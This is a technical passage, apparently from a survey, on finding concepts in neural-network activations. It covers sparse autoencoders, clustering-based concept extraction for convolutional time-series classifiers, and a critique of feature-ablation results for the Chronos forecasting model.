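$$z = \mathrm{ReLU}\big(W_{\text{enc}}(x-b_{\text{pre}})+b_{\text{enc}}\big), \qquad \hat{x} = W_{\text{dec}}\,z + b_{\text{pre}}.$$

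Here $x$ is an activation, such as the 32 numbers at one time step, and $\hat{x}$ is its reconstruction. The weight matrices $W$ and the offsets $b$ are learned, and ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. The list $z$ is one row of $U$, and each column of $W_{\text{dec}}$ is a feature, or candidate concept. Without the ReLU and the sparsity, training would improve little on PCA, which already minimises the reconstruction error when the encoder and decoder are both linear, as *Position* (2025) points out.

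The older way to keep $z$ sparse is an L1 penalty, which adds the sum of the entries of $z$ to the loss:

$$\mathcal{L} = \|x-\hat{x}\|^2 + \lambda \sum_j z_j.$$

A larger $\lambda$ turns more features off, but it also shrinks those that stay on. Suppose a single feature of length one is present with strength $s$, and the autoencoder assigns it strength $z$. The loss is then $(s-z)^2+\lambda z$, which is smallest at $z=s-\lambda/2$. With $s=2$ and $\lambda=0.4$, the autoencoder would assign a strength of 1.8.

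Gao and colleagues used TopK instead, which keeps the $k$ largest entries of $z$ and sets the rest to zero. The loss is then just the reconstruction error, with no penalty to shrink the remaining entries, and the analyst can set the number of active features directly. TopK reconstructed language-model activations better than the L1 version at the same sparsity. A drawback is that every input gets the same number of features. The variant in *BatchTopK Sparse Autoencoders* (2024) keeps the largest entries across a whole batch, so some inputs can use more features than others. This could suit signals, since a flat stretch of ECG presumably needs fewer features than a spike.

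During training, many features may stop activating. These dead features usually stay dead because the reconstruction error doesn't correct a feature that never activates. Gao and colleagues found that up to 90% of features could be dead without countermeasures. They initialised the encoder as the transpose of the decoder, and added a second loss that trains dead features to predict what the live ones failed to reconstruct. With both measures, only 7% of features were dead in their largest autoencoder, which had 16 million features and was trained on GPT-4 activations from 40 billion tokens.

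Allowing fewer active features makes each input easier to read but worsens the reconstruction. A dictionary can do well on both measures without containing useful concepts. In the three-piece example, a dictionary that stored each piece as its own entry would rebuild the table perfectly with one active feature per piece, but it would not capture any pattern shared between pieces. Gao and colleagues make the same point about an infinitely wide autoencoder with $k=1$.

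How good a reconstruction looks also depends on the measure. In "Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders", replacing GPT-4's activations with the largest autoencoder's reconstructions left GPT-4 predicting text only about as well as a model trained with 10% of its compute. The same autoencoder scored 98.2% on a common measure that compares this damage with the damage from setting all the activations to zero.

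Another weakness is that the encoder must estimate the amounts in a single step. According to *Evaluating Sparse Autoencoders* (2025), theory guarantees that one step will find the right amounts only when the dictionary's directions barely overlap. Choi, Lim and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond SAEs*, measured the effect on synthetic activations built from known dictionaries. When the true dictionary had 3,072 entries, a TopK autoencoder found directions with an average cosine similarity of 0.98 to the true ones, where 1 is a perfect match. Solving for each input's amounts separately, with the learned dictionary fixed, raised their correlation with the true amounts from 0.86 to 0.95. With 12,288 entries, the similarity fell to 0.18, and solving for the amounts separately could no longer help.

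Choi and colleagues' own method solves for the amounts separately throughout training, which takes more computation. It recovered the dictionaries almost perfectly in all 16 settings they tried. But they built the data as sparse sums of fixed directions, as these methods assume, and real activations may not fit that assumption.

### Choosing the layer, the number of concepts and the constraint

Most methods use a late layer. Fel, Boutin and colleagues compared four stages of ResNet50 and found that the concepts and their importance scores were generally best at the last stage. However, late layers merge patterns, which can be a disadvantage. Gao and colleagues used a layer five-sixths of the way through GPT-4 because the final layers specialise in predicting the next token.

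For signals, the receptive field also matters. It can be too short to cover a whole spike, as in the heartbeat network, or too long to show where a pattern is. A sensible approach is to start with the last layer that still localises patterns and use an earlier layer for concepts that look mixed.

The number of concepts is harder to choose, because the best achievable reconstruction error never gets worse when the analyst adds more. Vielhaben and colleagues add concepts until they reach a target completeness, but the target itself is arbitrary. Five concepts covered 0.89 of the class weights in one version of ResNet50 and only 0.49 in another with the same architecture and different training. Clustering methods can use the silhouette, which compares distances within and between clusters. Whatever the rule, the analyst should look at the results for three faults:

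- A merged concept has strong examples of two or more unrelated kinds, such as wide spikes and loose-electrode noise. More concepts or an earlier layer may separate them.
- Split concepts have nearly the same direction, or share out examples of what looks like one pattern. The analyst can ask for fewer concepts or treat the group as one subspace.
- An empty concept has amounts close to zero almost everywhere. In a sparse autoencoder it is a dead feature. In PCA it often means that one broad component has absorbed the rest.

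Splitting a concept into several features is sometimes correct. In *A Geometric View for Understanding Concept Learning and Neuron Interpretation*, Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2026) treat a concept as a set of inputs and ask which sets the features of a ReLU autoencoder can pick out. Each feature is active on one side of a flat boundary, so the region where several features are active together includes everything between any two of its members. If a network represents heart rate along one direction, no such combination can pick out "abnormal rate" alone, because normal rates lie between the slow and the fast ones. Adding more features to the combination wouldn't change that, but one feature for slow rates and another for fast rates would describe the network correctly.

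The right constraint depends on the activations and on how much data there is. K-means is adequate when each piece contains one pattern, as with neatly cut heartbeats, and its concepts are easy to illustrate with examples. NMF suits overlapping patterns but needs non-negative activations, so it works after a ReLU but not directly on most transformer layers. NMF may also have several equally good solutions, although Fel, Picard and colleagues saw little variation between runs, which was not guaranteed. PCA is most useful as a benchmark for reconstruction, since no other method can achieve a lower error with the same number of directions. A sparse autoencoder makes sense when a layer represents far more patterns than it has filters and there are enough activations to train it. A two-class heartbeat network with 32 filters probably meets neither condition, so NMF on single time steps would be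 a better first choice.

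## Finding concepts in time-series classifiers

A concept discovery method for signals has to define its own pieces, because a recording has no visible objects to cut out. It must also determine how many concepts there are, where each one lies in a recording, and whether to show it over time or by frequency. MultiVISION (2022), ECLAD-ts (2025) and CENDRe (July 2026) make these choices differently for convolutional time-series classifiers.

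### Windows or single time steps

MultiVISION, by Younis, Zerr and Ahmadi, takes its pieces of input from the places where a network responds most strongly. Younis, Hakmeh and Ahmadi (2023) describe a closely related procedure in *MTS2Graph*. For each filter, they choose a threshold that 5% of its activations exceed. For each activation above the threshold, they cut out the piece of input in that unit's receptive field. They then cluster the pieces from each layer by shape and use the median of each cluster as its representative. In the heartbeat network, a third-layer filter has 200 activations per recording, so about ten would exceed the threshold on average, each yielding a piece 19 measurements long.

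For recordings with several channels, Younis and colleagues also run the network on every combination of channels, setting the others to zero. Three channels give seven combinations, but the 12 channels of a standard hospital ECG would give 4,095. Zeroing channels also has the same drawback as ACE's grey padding, because the network was probably not trained on such recordings.

Holzapfel and colleagues point out that MultiVISION fails in deep networks. The ten-block InceptionTime has a receptive field of 343 steps, more than twice the 150 steps of a GunPoint recording, so a window of that size centred on any step extends past both ends of the recording. Every piece the algorithm sorts is therefore a complete recording instead of a pattern within one.

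When Holzapfel and colleagues tested MultiVISION on GunPoint, it marked areas too broad to be informative. They had replaced its clustering algorithm with k-means and kept only the top 1% of activations, but neither change lengthens the windows it marks. They suggest that MultiVISION might become usable if it displayed only the measurements that noticeably influence a unit, which may cover a much shorter stretch than the unit's receptive field.

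ECLAD-ts, their own method, adapts an image method called ECLAD and uses single time steps as its pieces. It describes each step by the activations of several layers. Later layers often have fewer time steps than the input, so ECLAD-ts first stretches each layer's activations to the input's length by linear interpolation, which is called upsampling. The descriptor of time step $t$ in recording $x$ is the list

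$$d_x(t) = \big[\,U(a_1)(t),\; U(a_2)(t),\; \dots,\; U(a_L)(t)\,\big],$$

where $a_l$ is the table of activations in layer $l$ and $U$ is the upsampling. For InceptionTime, the list covers the last four of the ten blocks. K-means then clusters the descriptors from at least 2,560 recordings, and each centroid defines a concept. The concept mask is 1 at every step whose descriptor is closest to that centroid and 0 elsewhere.

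Suppose a recording has four time steps. An early layer has one filter, with activations 0, 2, 2 and 0. A late layer also has one filter but only two time steps, with activations 0 and 3, which upsampling turns into 0, 1, 2 and 3. K-means has produced two centroids, (0, 0) for the background and (2, 3) for a spike.

| Time step | Descriptor | Squared distance to background | Squared distance to spike | Concept |
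|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (0, 0) | 0 | 13 | background |
| 2 | (2, 1) | 5 | 4 | spike |
| 3 | (2, 2) | 8 | 1 | spike |
| 4 | (0, 3) | 9 | 4 | spike |

The spike's mask is therefore 0, 1, 1, 1.

Because the distance adds up differences over all filters, a layer with many filters or large activations can dominate the result. *Explaining deep learning for ECG using time-localized clusters* (Boubekki, Patlatzoglou and colleagues, 2025) presents a similar method that guards against this by scaling each layer's activation vector to the same length at every time step. It then gives more weight to late layers, which have fewer time steps.

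They applied it to a network that assigns five diagnostic labels to 12-channel ECGs. With 20 clusters, the descriptors divided each beat into phases that cardiologists recognise, although nobody had trained the network to label those phases. For example, three clusters corresponded to the start, peak and end of the T wave, the slow wave after the main spike.

Boubekki and colleagues then trained a random forest, a classifier made of many decision trees, using only the share of each recording that fell into each cluster. It agreed with the network on 93% of the label decisions. That figure overstates how well the forest matched the network, because a forest trained on the raw signal agreed on 79% while finding only 20% of the labels the network had assigned. The forest trained on clusters found 75% of them. The clusters evidently keep much of the information behind the predictions, even without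 their order in time.

One of their recordings, similar to the heartbeat example, contained three premature ventricular beats in ten seconds and was labeled "conduction disturbance". The network classified it as normal, even though the premature beats fell into a cluster associated with conduction disturbance. So the network represented these beats distinctively, but they did not change its classification. Finding a concept in the activations is therefore not evidence that the concept determined a particular prediction.

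### How many concepts to look for

With k-means, the analyst must set the number of centroids in advance. Holzapfel and colleagues tried 3, 5, 10, 15 and 20, then chose which result to show by inspecting them. They list sensitivity to this number as a weakness. Choosing by eye also favours concepts that look familiar, so the analyst may reject a setting that reveals a real but strange pattern.

*CENDRe* estimates the number of concepts from the activations in two stages. K-means first groups the descriptors into 50 small clusters, deliberately more than the expected number of concepts. The second stage repeatedly merges the two groups of clusters that are closest on average. This produces one grouping for each number of concepts from two to ten, and CENDRe keeps the one with the highest average silhouette score.

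For one small cluster, let $a$ be its average distance to the others in its group and $b$ its average distance to the members of the nearest other group. Its silhouette score is

$$s = \frac{b-a}{\max(a,b)}.$$

With $a=0.2$ and $b=0.8$, the score is 0.75. A score near zero means the small cluster lies between two groups, and a negative score means it would fit better in the other group.

The second stage uses cosine distance, which compares the directions of two descriptors and ignores their lengths. A strong and a weak example of the same pattern can therefore end up in one concept even if k-means separated them. Each small cluster also counts equally in the average, however many time steps it contains. This can help a rare pattern if it got its own small cluster in the first stage.

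An analyst still has to choose the number of small clusters, but this choice matters much less. On four synthetic datasets, doubling it changed the number of concepts by only 0.02 on average. A variant that used HDBSCAN, an algorithm that finds dense regions, was less reliable. On one dataset it added about 3.7 concepts with each doubling, and in some other runs it classed all 50 small clusters as noise and returned no concepts.

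Across five real datasets, the silhouette version found between two and five concepts. The procedure always returns at least two groups, so it cannot show that the data has none. It also cannot return more than ten unless the analyst extends the search.

### Where a concept lies in the recording

The four-step example shows two problems with ECLAD-ts masks. ECLAD-ts assigns step 4 to the spike only because of the late layer, since the early layer's activation there is zero. A late activation also depends on a long stretch of input, but upsampling places it at a single position, so the mask marks the wrong place if the measurements that caused the activation lie to one side of that position.

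The other problem is that the late-layer value of 1 at step 2 was interpolated rather than computed by the network. If ECLAD-ts had copied each late activation twice, giving 0, 0, 3 and 3, the descriptor at step 2 would have been (2, 0) and the step would have joined the background. The edges of a mask can therefore depend on the upsampling method.

CENDRe still upsamples to find its concepts, but it goes back through the network to locate them. It first measures how clearly a time step belongs to its concept. The similarity between a descriptor $z$ and the centre $\mu$ of a small cluster is $1/(1+\|z-\mu\|)$, which is 1 when they coincide and falls towards 0 with distance. The presence score of concept $k$ at step $t$ is

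$$\rho_k(x,t) = \frac{1}{1+\|z_t-\mu_{\text{own}}\|} \;-\; \text{average over } \mu \text{ outside } k \text{ of } \frac{1}{1+\|z_t-\mu\|},$$

where $\mu_{\text{own}}$ is the nearest centre. CENDRe averages the score over all the steps assigned to the concept and writes the result as $\bar\rho_k$.

If the two centroids in the example stand for two small clusters, step 3 is at distance 1 from the spike and 2.83 from the background. Its presence score is 1/2 − 1/3.83, or about 0.24. Step 2, which barely qualified, scores 0.02, and step 4 scores 0.08. The average is about 0.12.

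The mask comes from the gradient of this average with respect to each measurement in the input:

$$m_k^{\text{time}}(x) = \max\big(0,\; \nabla_x\, \bar\rho_k(x)\big).$$

A measurement gets a high value if raising it slightly would make the concept more clearly present. In the heartbeat network, a third-layer activation can depend on 19 measurements, and the gradient shows how strongly the concept depends on each. To reduce noise, CENDRe averages the gradients over five copies of the recording, each with small random disturbances. It also produces a separate mask for every channel, whereas ECLAD-ts has to copy one mask to all channels and distinguish the channels later by importance.

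The two kinds of mask can look different. On artificial signals containing a square bump, ECLAD-ts marked the whole square, while CENDRe put most weight on its corners. The corners may be all the network needs to recognise a square, in which case the narrower mask is more faithful. But a low gradient on the flat top does not prove that removing it would leave the network's output unchanged.

The formula can also miss downward waves. If lowering a measurement makes an inverted wave more clearly present, the gradient is negative and CENDRe discards it. The masks do not miss all such waves, since one concept on the heartbeat dataset ECG200 marks the main downward deflection. Still, an analyst looking for them should also plot the negative part of the gradient.

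### Showing the same concept by frequency

Some patterns span a whole recording. If the heartbeat network had learned the recording machine's hum, at 50 Hz for example, a time mask would cover every measurement without showing why. The Fourier transform makes such a pattern visible by writing a signal as a sum of waves, each with a frequency, an amplitude and a phase (its starting position). A 200-measurement recording at 250 measurements per second yields frequencies from 0 to 125 Hz in steps of 1.25 Hz, and the hum would appear at only one of them.

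The network itself takes measurements as input, not frequencies. Vielhaben, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2023), in *Explainable AI for Time Series via Virtual Inspection Layers*, solved this by adding two steps in front of the trained network:

$$f(x) = f\big(\mathcal{F}^{-1}(\mathcal{F}(x))\big).$$

The Fourier transform $\mathcal{F}$ converts the recording into frequencies, and its inverse converts them back into exactly the same recording, so the predictions do not change and the classifier needs no retraining. Because the frequencies are now an intermediate stage of the computation, the backward pass can continue through the inverse transform and assign a value to each frequency.

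Vielhaben and colleagues used this to explain single predictions. One of their networks classified voice recordings by the speaker's sex. In the time domain, its attributions were spread fairly evenly across the loud part of the recording and revealed no strategy. In the frequency domain, they showed that the network relied on a fundamental frequency between 180 and 200 Hz, which is typical of female voices, and on the harmonics above it.

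*CENDRe* applies the same construction to the presence score. It asks how the score would change if the power at one frequency rose slightly while the phase stayed the same. Power is the square of the amplitude $r$, so $\log P = 2\log r$, and a small change in $\log P$ is $2/r$ times the change in $r$. The frequency mask is therefore

$$m_k^{\text{freq}}(\omega) = \max\left(0,\; \frac{\partial \bar\rho_k}{\partial \log P_\omega}\right) = \max\left(0,\; \frac{r_\omega}{2}\,\frac{\partial \bar\rho_k}{\partial r_\omega}\right)$$

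for frequency $\omega$. If a wave has amplitude 4 and the presence score rises by 0.03 per unit of amplitude, the mask value is 4/2 × 0.03, or 0.06.

Because the formula includes the amplitude, a frequency that is missing from the recording always gets zero, even if the network depends on its absence. A strong frequency gets a high value even when the slope is modest, so the peaks of the mask may partly repeat the peaks of the signal. On FordA, a dataset of engine noise, both concepts peaked in the band that contained the strongest part of the signal. Plotting the mask beside the recording's spectrum would show whether the mask adds any information.

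The time mask and the frequency mask display the same concept in two ways, and CENDRe clusters the same descriptors for both. A useful rule is to prefer the view in which the concept is compact, as two of CENDRe's examples illustrate.

In the first case, a network used accelerometer data from a robot dog to tell whether the robot was walking on cement or carpet. Each surface had one concept, and both concepts covered the whole recording of about half a second. Apart from the surface, they differed only in their frequency masks. One mask had sharp peaks near 8 and 14 Hz, while the other had a peak near 8 Hz and a low ridge up to about 30 Hz.

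The second example comes from sensors that monitor silicon wafer manufacturing. One concept marked the abrupt change at the start of the process, which was easy to see in the time domain. Its frequency mask was an almost even comb across the entire range, because a sudden step contains nearly all frequencies. Someone who saw only the mask might conclude that the network had learned a complicated mixture of vibrations.

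Neither the time view nor the frequency view is enough for a short burst of vibration. CENDRe can instead use a short-time Fourier transform, which analyses overlapping windows to show both when and at what frequency a concept occurs. This makes the frequencies coarser. With windows of 50 measurements, the heartbeat recording would have frequency steps of 5 Hz instead of 1.25 Hz. CENDRe's tests of this option are only illustrative and don't measure how accurate the resulting masks are.

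### Hand movements, a metal press and faulty bearings

GunPoint is a convenient test because earlier research had identified the small movements that separate its two classes. In *Concept extraction for time series with ECLAD*, Holzapfel, Posada-Moreno and Trimpe (2024) report a first trial in which they extracted ten concepts from an InceptionTime network with 97.5% accuracy. The most important was the smooth curve just after the hand's highest position. They also used the concepts to examine a recording that the network had wrongly assigned to the positive class, and found that it contained this curve but lacked two concepts normally present.

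The same team used ECLAD-ts and found concepts matching both known details, the extra lift and the overshoot. CENDRe returned four concepts, all on the upward and downward movements and none on the pause between them. Its frequency masks peaked between 0.3 and 0.6 Hz, which indicates little more than that the gesture is slow.

The three analyses agree on roughly which parts of the recording the networks use. However, the upward and downward movements take up about two of its five seconds, so an analysis could fairly easily highlight them by chance. The researchers also judged the match by eye, knowing what they hoped to find.

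The press data are closer to an industrial application. In *Right on Time*, Kraus, Steinmann and colleagues (2024) recorded sensor data from a high-speed press that shapes sheet metal. The task is to separate normal from faulty production. The press ran at different speeds, such as 80 and 225 strokes per minute, and parts of the sensor curve change with the speed. A network may learn to recognise the speed instead of the fault, so they marked the speed-dependent parts as confounders.

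ECLAD-ts separated the background, one type of slope and the dip in the middle of the curve. It rated the slopes of one class as very important, and experts consider the beginning and end of these slopes most informative. In a misclassified recording, the network had apparently mistaken a slope of one class for one of the other. This diagnosis is plausible and useful, but Holzapfel and colleagues did not compare their masks with the marked confounders, the obvious way to check whether the network relied on the press's speed. The network's validation accuracy of 99.7% does not rule out such a shortcut.

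Frequency masks are most useful for rotating machinery. In the CWRU dataset, two accelerometers on a test rig measure vibration 12,000 times per second from healthy bearings and bearings with faults in one of three places. Most of CENDRe's concepts occurred in only one of the four classes. The clearest had a sharp peak near 2,000 Hz on the drive-end sensor and weaker activity near 250 and 1,000 Hz on the fan-end sensor. Two others had weaker bands between about 800 and 1,000 Hz.

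*CENDRe* describes these as characteristic fault frequencies, but that term usually means the rate at which rolling elements pass the damage in a bearing, which on this rig is on the order of a hundred times a second. Each pass causes a knock that makes the surrounding metal ring at much higher frequencies, so a peak near 2,000 Hz is more likely to come from the ringing. Engineers do inspect the ringing, so the result is sensible, but ringing depends partly on the machine, and a network that relies on it might fail on another one.

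A second set of bearings, from Paderborn University, gave similar results. Two networks with different architectures both had concepts with bands around 0.6 to 1.3, 2, 3.4 and 10 kHz, in the region where engineers look for ringing. But the networks divided these bands among their concepts differently, and some concepts appeared in more than one class. The results therefore agree only on which frequencies matter, and some of that agreement may reflect where the vibrations are strongest.

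### Starting from attributions or from the data

It is also possible to find recurring patterns without clustering a classifier's activations. Meng, Kan and colleagues (2025), in *Implet*, start from attribution maps. Their method looks for stretches in which the attributions are consistently high and scores a stretch from step $l$ to step $r$ as

$$s(l,r) = \sum_{i=l}^{r} |w_i| + \lambda\,(r-l+1),$$

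where $w_i$ is the normalised attribution at step $i$ and $\lambda$ is 0.1. A stretch qualifies if its score is at least 1 and it is between three steps and half the recording long. As printed, the formula cannot be quite right. Both terms grow with length, so the best stretch would always be the longest one allowed. On recordings of 24 steps, the reported stretches typically had a length of three, so the published code probably does something different.

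Implet then clusters the stretches by both shape and attributions, choosing the number of clusters by silhouette score. It compares them with dynamic time warping, which warps one curve in time to align it with another. Meng and colleagues argue that this suits networks whose pooling layers make them less sensitive to slight warping. For the heartbeat network it could be harmful, because a normal spike and a wide one may align well even though their width is what distinguishes them medically. The clustering could then separate them only by their attributions.

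On GunPoint, Implet found one cluster of upward movements and one of downward movements in each class. Each cluster included movements by both actors, despite visible differences in how they moved.

Meng and colleagues also tested whether the classifiers needed these stretches. They replaced each stretch with a smooth random curve on 13 datasets, using two networks. This nearly always reduced accuracy more than replacing random stretches of the same length. In another test, they searched new recordings for stretches that resembled the cluster centres in shape alone. Removing these reduced accuracy almost as much on most datasets, which is good evidence that the clusters capture patterns the classifiers use.

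The method was less effective on InceptionTime, which may still identify the class from the rest of the recording. It also did poorly on FordA, where the important information is a frequency that recurs throughout. Removing all the stretches at once helped with some attribution methods on InceptionTime but hardly helped on the simpler network.

Implet can show that certain shapes recur where the attributions are high. It assumes the attributions are accurate and provides no direct evidence of how the network represents the shapes. Two segments in the same cluster might have quite different activations. But it works with any classifier for which an attribution map is available.

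ConceptTime, published in November 2026 by Abeywickrama and colleagues, begins with the data and a forecasting network. For one channel, its surprise at time $t$ is

$$s_t = \frac12\left(\log\sigma_t^2 + \frac{(x_t-\mu_t)^2}{\sigma_t^2}\right),$$

where $\mu_t$ is the forecast, $\sigma_t$ its predicted uncertainty and $x_t$ the actual measurement. An error of 2 gives a surprise of 2 if the predicted uncertainty was 1, but only about 1.5 if it was 4. ConceptTime cuts the recording into segments of 8 to 40 steps so that the boundaries fall where the total surprise is greatest.

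A concept then describes how segments match or depart from the forecast. In a long ECG, a flat stretch between beats and a flat stretch where a beat was due could belong to different concepts despite looking identical. Segments with different shapes can also belong to the same concept if they were equally predictable. This makes the concepts harder to recognise on a plot, and someone has to interpret what they mean afterwards.

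ConceptTime's distances to the nearest concepts also indicate whether the vocabulary fits a recording. When Abeywickrama and colleagues added increasing noise to recordings of human movement, these distances separated noisy from clean recordings with a score of 0.86 to 0.99, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, while the classifier's confidence scored close to chance. A similar check would be useful for ECLAD-ts, which assigns every time step to a concept, however distant.

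Predicting from concepts alone lowers accuracy on some datasets but not others. On human movement data, ConceptTime reached 88.9%, compared with 97.3% for the best conventional classifier, while on epilepsy recordings it was slightly ahead at 98.4%. Its concepts explain only its own classifier, because the forecaster receives no activations from any other network.

### Why these methods need convolutional networks

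ECLAD-ts and CENDRe both assume that a pattern produces nearly the same activations wherever it occurs. A convolutional network roughly satisfies this because it applies the same filters at every time step. If a spike occurs ten steps later, its activations shift with it, and its descriptors stay close to the same centroid. The match is imperfect near the ends of a recording, where padding enters the receptive field, and in layers that skip time steps.

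Transformers and recurrent networks do not describe each time step in a way that stays the same when the pattern moves. A transformer usually adds information about position to its input and can mix information from all time steps in every layer, so the activations at one step may describe something far away. In a recurrent network, the activations also depend on earlier steps. Clustering single steps would still return groups, but these might reflect a spike's position or what came before it more than the spike itself. *CENDRe* leaves the extension to transformers and state-space models, a newer type of sequence network, to future work. The Fourier step would carry over unchanged, since it needs only an input that can be transformed and then recovered.

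## Sparse autoencoders on forecasting and clinical models

A transformer's activations at one time step can combine information about the current pattern, its position and earlier events, and clustering has to assign that combination to a single group. A sparse autoencoder reconstructs each activation from a few entries of a large dictionary, so it can in principle represent each kind of information with a separate feature. Transformer activations also contain negative numbers, which standard NMF can't handle, and a large forecasting model processes enough data to train a dictionary with thousands of entries. Researchers who study transformers and forecasting models therefore mostly use sparse autoencoders.

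Chronos-T5-Large, the forecasting model studied in *Dissecting Chronos* (Mishra, 2026), is also convenient to analyze because it is built like the language model T5. It scales each measurement and assigns it to one of 4,096 bins, so a series becomes a sequence of tokens, much like a sentence. Analysts can therefore apply methods developed for language models almost unchanged.

Forecasting models don't produce the class scores that tests like TCAV need, so the usual test is ablation. The analyst sets one feature to zero, rebuilds the activations without it, runs the rest of the network and measures how much worse the forecast becomes. The result depends heavily on which forecast the analyst uses for comparison.

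### What the features of Chronos respond to

Chronos-T5-Large has 710 million parameters. Its 24-block encoder reads the past measurements, and its 24-block decoder produces the forecast. Every token has 1,024 activations at each block. Mishra trained autoencoders at six points: an early, a middle and the last encoder block, a middle and the last decoder block, and the cross-attention of the middle decoder block, which brings in information from the encoder. Each autoencoder has 8,192 features and uses the TopK rule to keep 64 of them active per token.

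Mishra labelled the features automatically by running synthetic series with known trends, seasonal cycles, level shifts, frequencies and noise through the model. Each feature was labelled with the property its activation correlated with most strongly, or left unlabelled if all its correlations fell below a threshold. In the encoder, the share of labelled features rose from 4.9% in the early block to 25.8% in the middle and 59.8% at the end. At the three decoder points, it was between 3.1% and 5.5%.

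The most common feature labels in the early block of Chronos are high frequency and high volatility. The middle block has 1,024 features for upward level shifts and only 45 for seasonality, while the last block has 1,439 for seasonality. Mishra concludes that Chronos first extracts local detail, then detects abrupt changes, and finally compresses a full description of the series for the decoder.

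The feature counts make this hierarchy less convincing. The shares of features that were ever active in the three encoder blocks were 4.8%, 23.3% and 54.0%, almost the same as the labelled shares, so nearly every active feature seems to have received a label. The last block may look richer only because its autoencoder had fewer dead features. Applying the measures that Gao and colleagues used against dead features might have produced a different hierarchy.

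The labels are also skewed toward upward changes. The middle block has 1,024 features labeled as upward level shifts but fewer than ten labeled as downward shifts, and 220 labeled as rising trends but 16 as falling trends. A network that detects abrupt changes should detect them in both directions. Features that only respond to high values would produce the same counts, because values are high after an upward shift and near the end of a rising trend.

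### Why every ablation did harm

Mishra then removed features one at a time while Chronos forecast 64 steps of ETT, a benchmark of measurements from electricity transformers. Mishra measured error with the continuous ranked probability score, which compares a forecast distribution with the value that occurred. The error rose after all 392 removals in the encoder. Mishra takes this as proof that each tested feature carries information that the model uses and cannot recover from the other features.

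A further experiment removed features cumulatively, first one, then two, then four and so on.

| Encoder block | Features tested | Median harm from removing one | Largest harm from removing one | Error at start and end of cumulative removal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 64 | 0.95 | 26.32 | 7.05 → 21.54 |
| Middle | 64 | 1.26 | 38.61 | 2.61 → 25.32 |
| Last | 64 | 2.98 | 11.65 | 3.62 → 2.73 |
| Last, larger run | 200 | 2.37 | 2.44 | 3.59 → 3.58 |

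The difficulty is that Mishra measured harm against the untouched model. To remove a feature, the analyst has to replace the model's activations with the autoencoder's reconstruction, which is never perfect. Write $E_{\text{orig}}$ for the error of the untouched model, $E_{\text{rec}}$ for the error with the full reconstruction, and $E_{-j}$ for the error with the reconstruction minus feature $j$. The reported harm is then a sum of two parts:

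$$E_{-j}-E_{\text{orig}} = \underbrace{(E_{-j}-E_{\text{rec}})}_{\text{effect of feature } j} + \underbrace{(E_{\text{rec}}-E_{\text{orig}})}_{\text{cost of the reconstruction}}.$$

Reconstruction error worsens the model's predictions by the same amount for every feature in a block. If that amount is large enough, every ablation makes the predictions worse, even when the ablated feature is never active.

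This almost certainly happened in the larger run on the last encoder block. Ablating one of the 200 features raised the error by 2.37 on average, with a standard deviation of only 0.03. When all 200 were removed together, the error stayed flat, at 3.59 near the start and 3.58 at the end. If each feature carried information that the model needed and could not find elsewhere, removing them all would have ruined the forecast. Redundancy between the features can't explain these results, because removing a single redundant feature should not raise the error. The simplest explanation is that nearly all of the 2.37 is reconstruction error. If so, the untouched model had an error of about 3.59 − 2.37 = 1.22, and inserting the autoencoder roughly tripled it.

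The run gives no evidence that any of these 200 features matters, but they are a small part of a dictionary of 8,192 and may be the wrong ones for ETT. The run also doesn't show that the last encoder block is unimportant, though Mishra ranks it below the middle block. The decoder receives information about the past only through the last block's output, so every forecast depends on what is represented there.

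In the smaller run on the same block, the error even fell from 3.62 to 2.73 as features were removed. Mishra suggests that the removed features help with other kinds of data but increase the error on ETT. That is possible, but the error did not fall in the larger run, so the drop may have been due to chance.

The evidence is more mixed for the early and middle blocks. The cumulative removals start from errors of 7.05 and 2.61, although the untouched model is the same in both cases, so these starting values must already include damage from the autoencoder, the first removed feature, or both. But damage that is equal for all features cannot explain why removing one feature in the middle block raises the error by 38.61, while removing any one of half the features raises it by 1.26 or less. Removing 64 features together also raised the error above 20 in both blocks. Some features in these blocks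 therefore probably affect the forecast, but a feature at or below the median may have no effect.

The individual numbers are uncertain because Mishra tested the early and middle blocks only in the small setting, with 256 windows of data and four sampled forecasts for each. In the last block, removing a single feature worsened the forecasts by up to 11.65 in that setting, but by no more than 2.44 in the run with four times the windows and twice the forecasts. If the 64 features were among the 200, which seems likely, then most of the variation in the small run was noise. The 38.61 therefore also needs to be checked in the larger setting. It is larger than the effect of removing all 64 features of that block at once. This might be noise too, or removing one feature may leave a combination of activations that the later layers have never received, so that they fail for reasons unrelated to the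 missing information.

The paper concludes more broadly that Chronos relies more on detecting abrupt changes than on recognising cycles. This conclusion is based on the middle block having both the most damaging ablations and many features labelled as level shifts. Mishra does not report a direct test, which would compare the damage from removing level-shift features with the damage from removing seasonal ones.

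### Comparing with the reconstruction

Liu and Xie (2026), in *TSAE*, define the effect of a feature in a way that avoids this problem. Let $h$ be the activation of a token, $\hat h$ its reconstruction, $\hat h^{(-i)}$ the reconstruction without feature $i$, $f$ the rest of the forecasting network, $y$ the true future values and $\ell$ the forecast error. The feature's score is the average over the data of

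$$\ell\big(f(\hat h^{(-i)}),\,y\big)-\ell\big(f(\hat h),\,y\big).$$

Both terms contain the reconstruction error, so it largely cancels. In the last encoder block of Chronos, the error is about 1.22 for the untouched model and about 3.59 both with and without the feature. With these values, comparing against the untouched model gives 2.37, while this formula gives 0.

They also describe a control that doesn't use the reconstruction. It subtracts the feature's contribution (its strength times its direction) from the original activation. This preserves whatever the autoencoder did not capture, so the right comparison is with the untouched model.

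Neither formula corrects for an autoencoder that reconstructs poorly. If the reconstruction triples the forecast error, the ablation measures what a feature does in a badly damaged model, and the intact model may respond differently. A paper should therefore report the reconstruction's effect on the forecast alongside the ablations.

### An autoencoder for several variables

Liu and Xie designed their autoencoder, also called TSAE, for forecasting models that handle several variables at once. They test it mainly on PatchTST, a transformer that cuts each variable's series into short overlapping patches and treats each patch as a token. They make three changes to a standard sparse autoencoder.

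The first is to split the dictionary. One part is shared by all variables, and each variable also has a small private part:

$$\hat h = D^{\text{shared}} z^{\text{shared}} + D_c^{\text{private}} z^{\text{private}} + b,$$

where $c$ is the variable that the token comes from, each $D$ is a dictionary, each $z$ lists the strengths of its features and $b$ is an offset. In an ECG with two electrodes, a shared feature might represent the main spike, which both electrodes record, while a private feature might represent the interference on one of them. With a single dictionary, the same feature could end up standing for different patterns on different electrodes. The split encourages a sensible division of labour but doesn't guarantee it.

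TSAE also separates the question of whether a feature is present from the question of how strong it is. A gate decides whether the feature is on, and another part of the encoder estimates its strength:

$$z = \mathbf{1}[g(h)>0]\cdot m(h).$$

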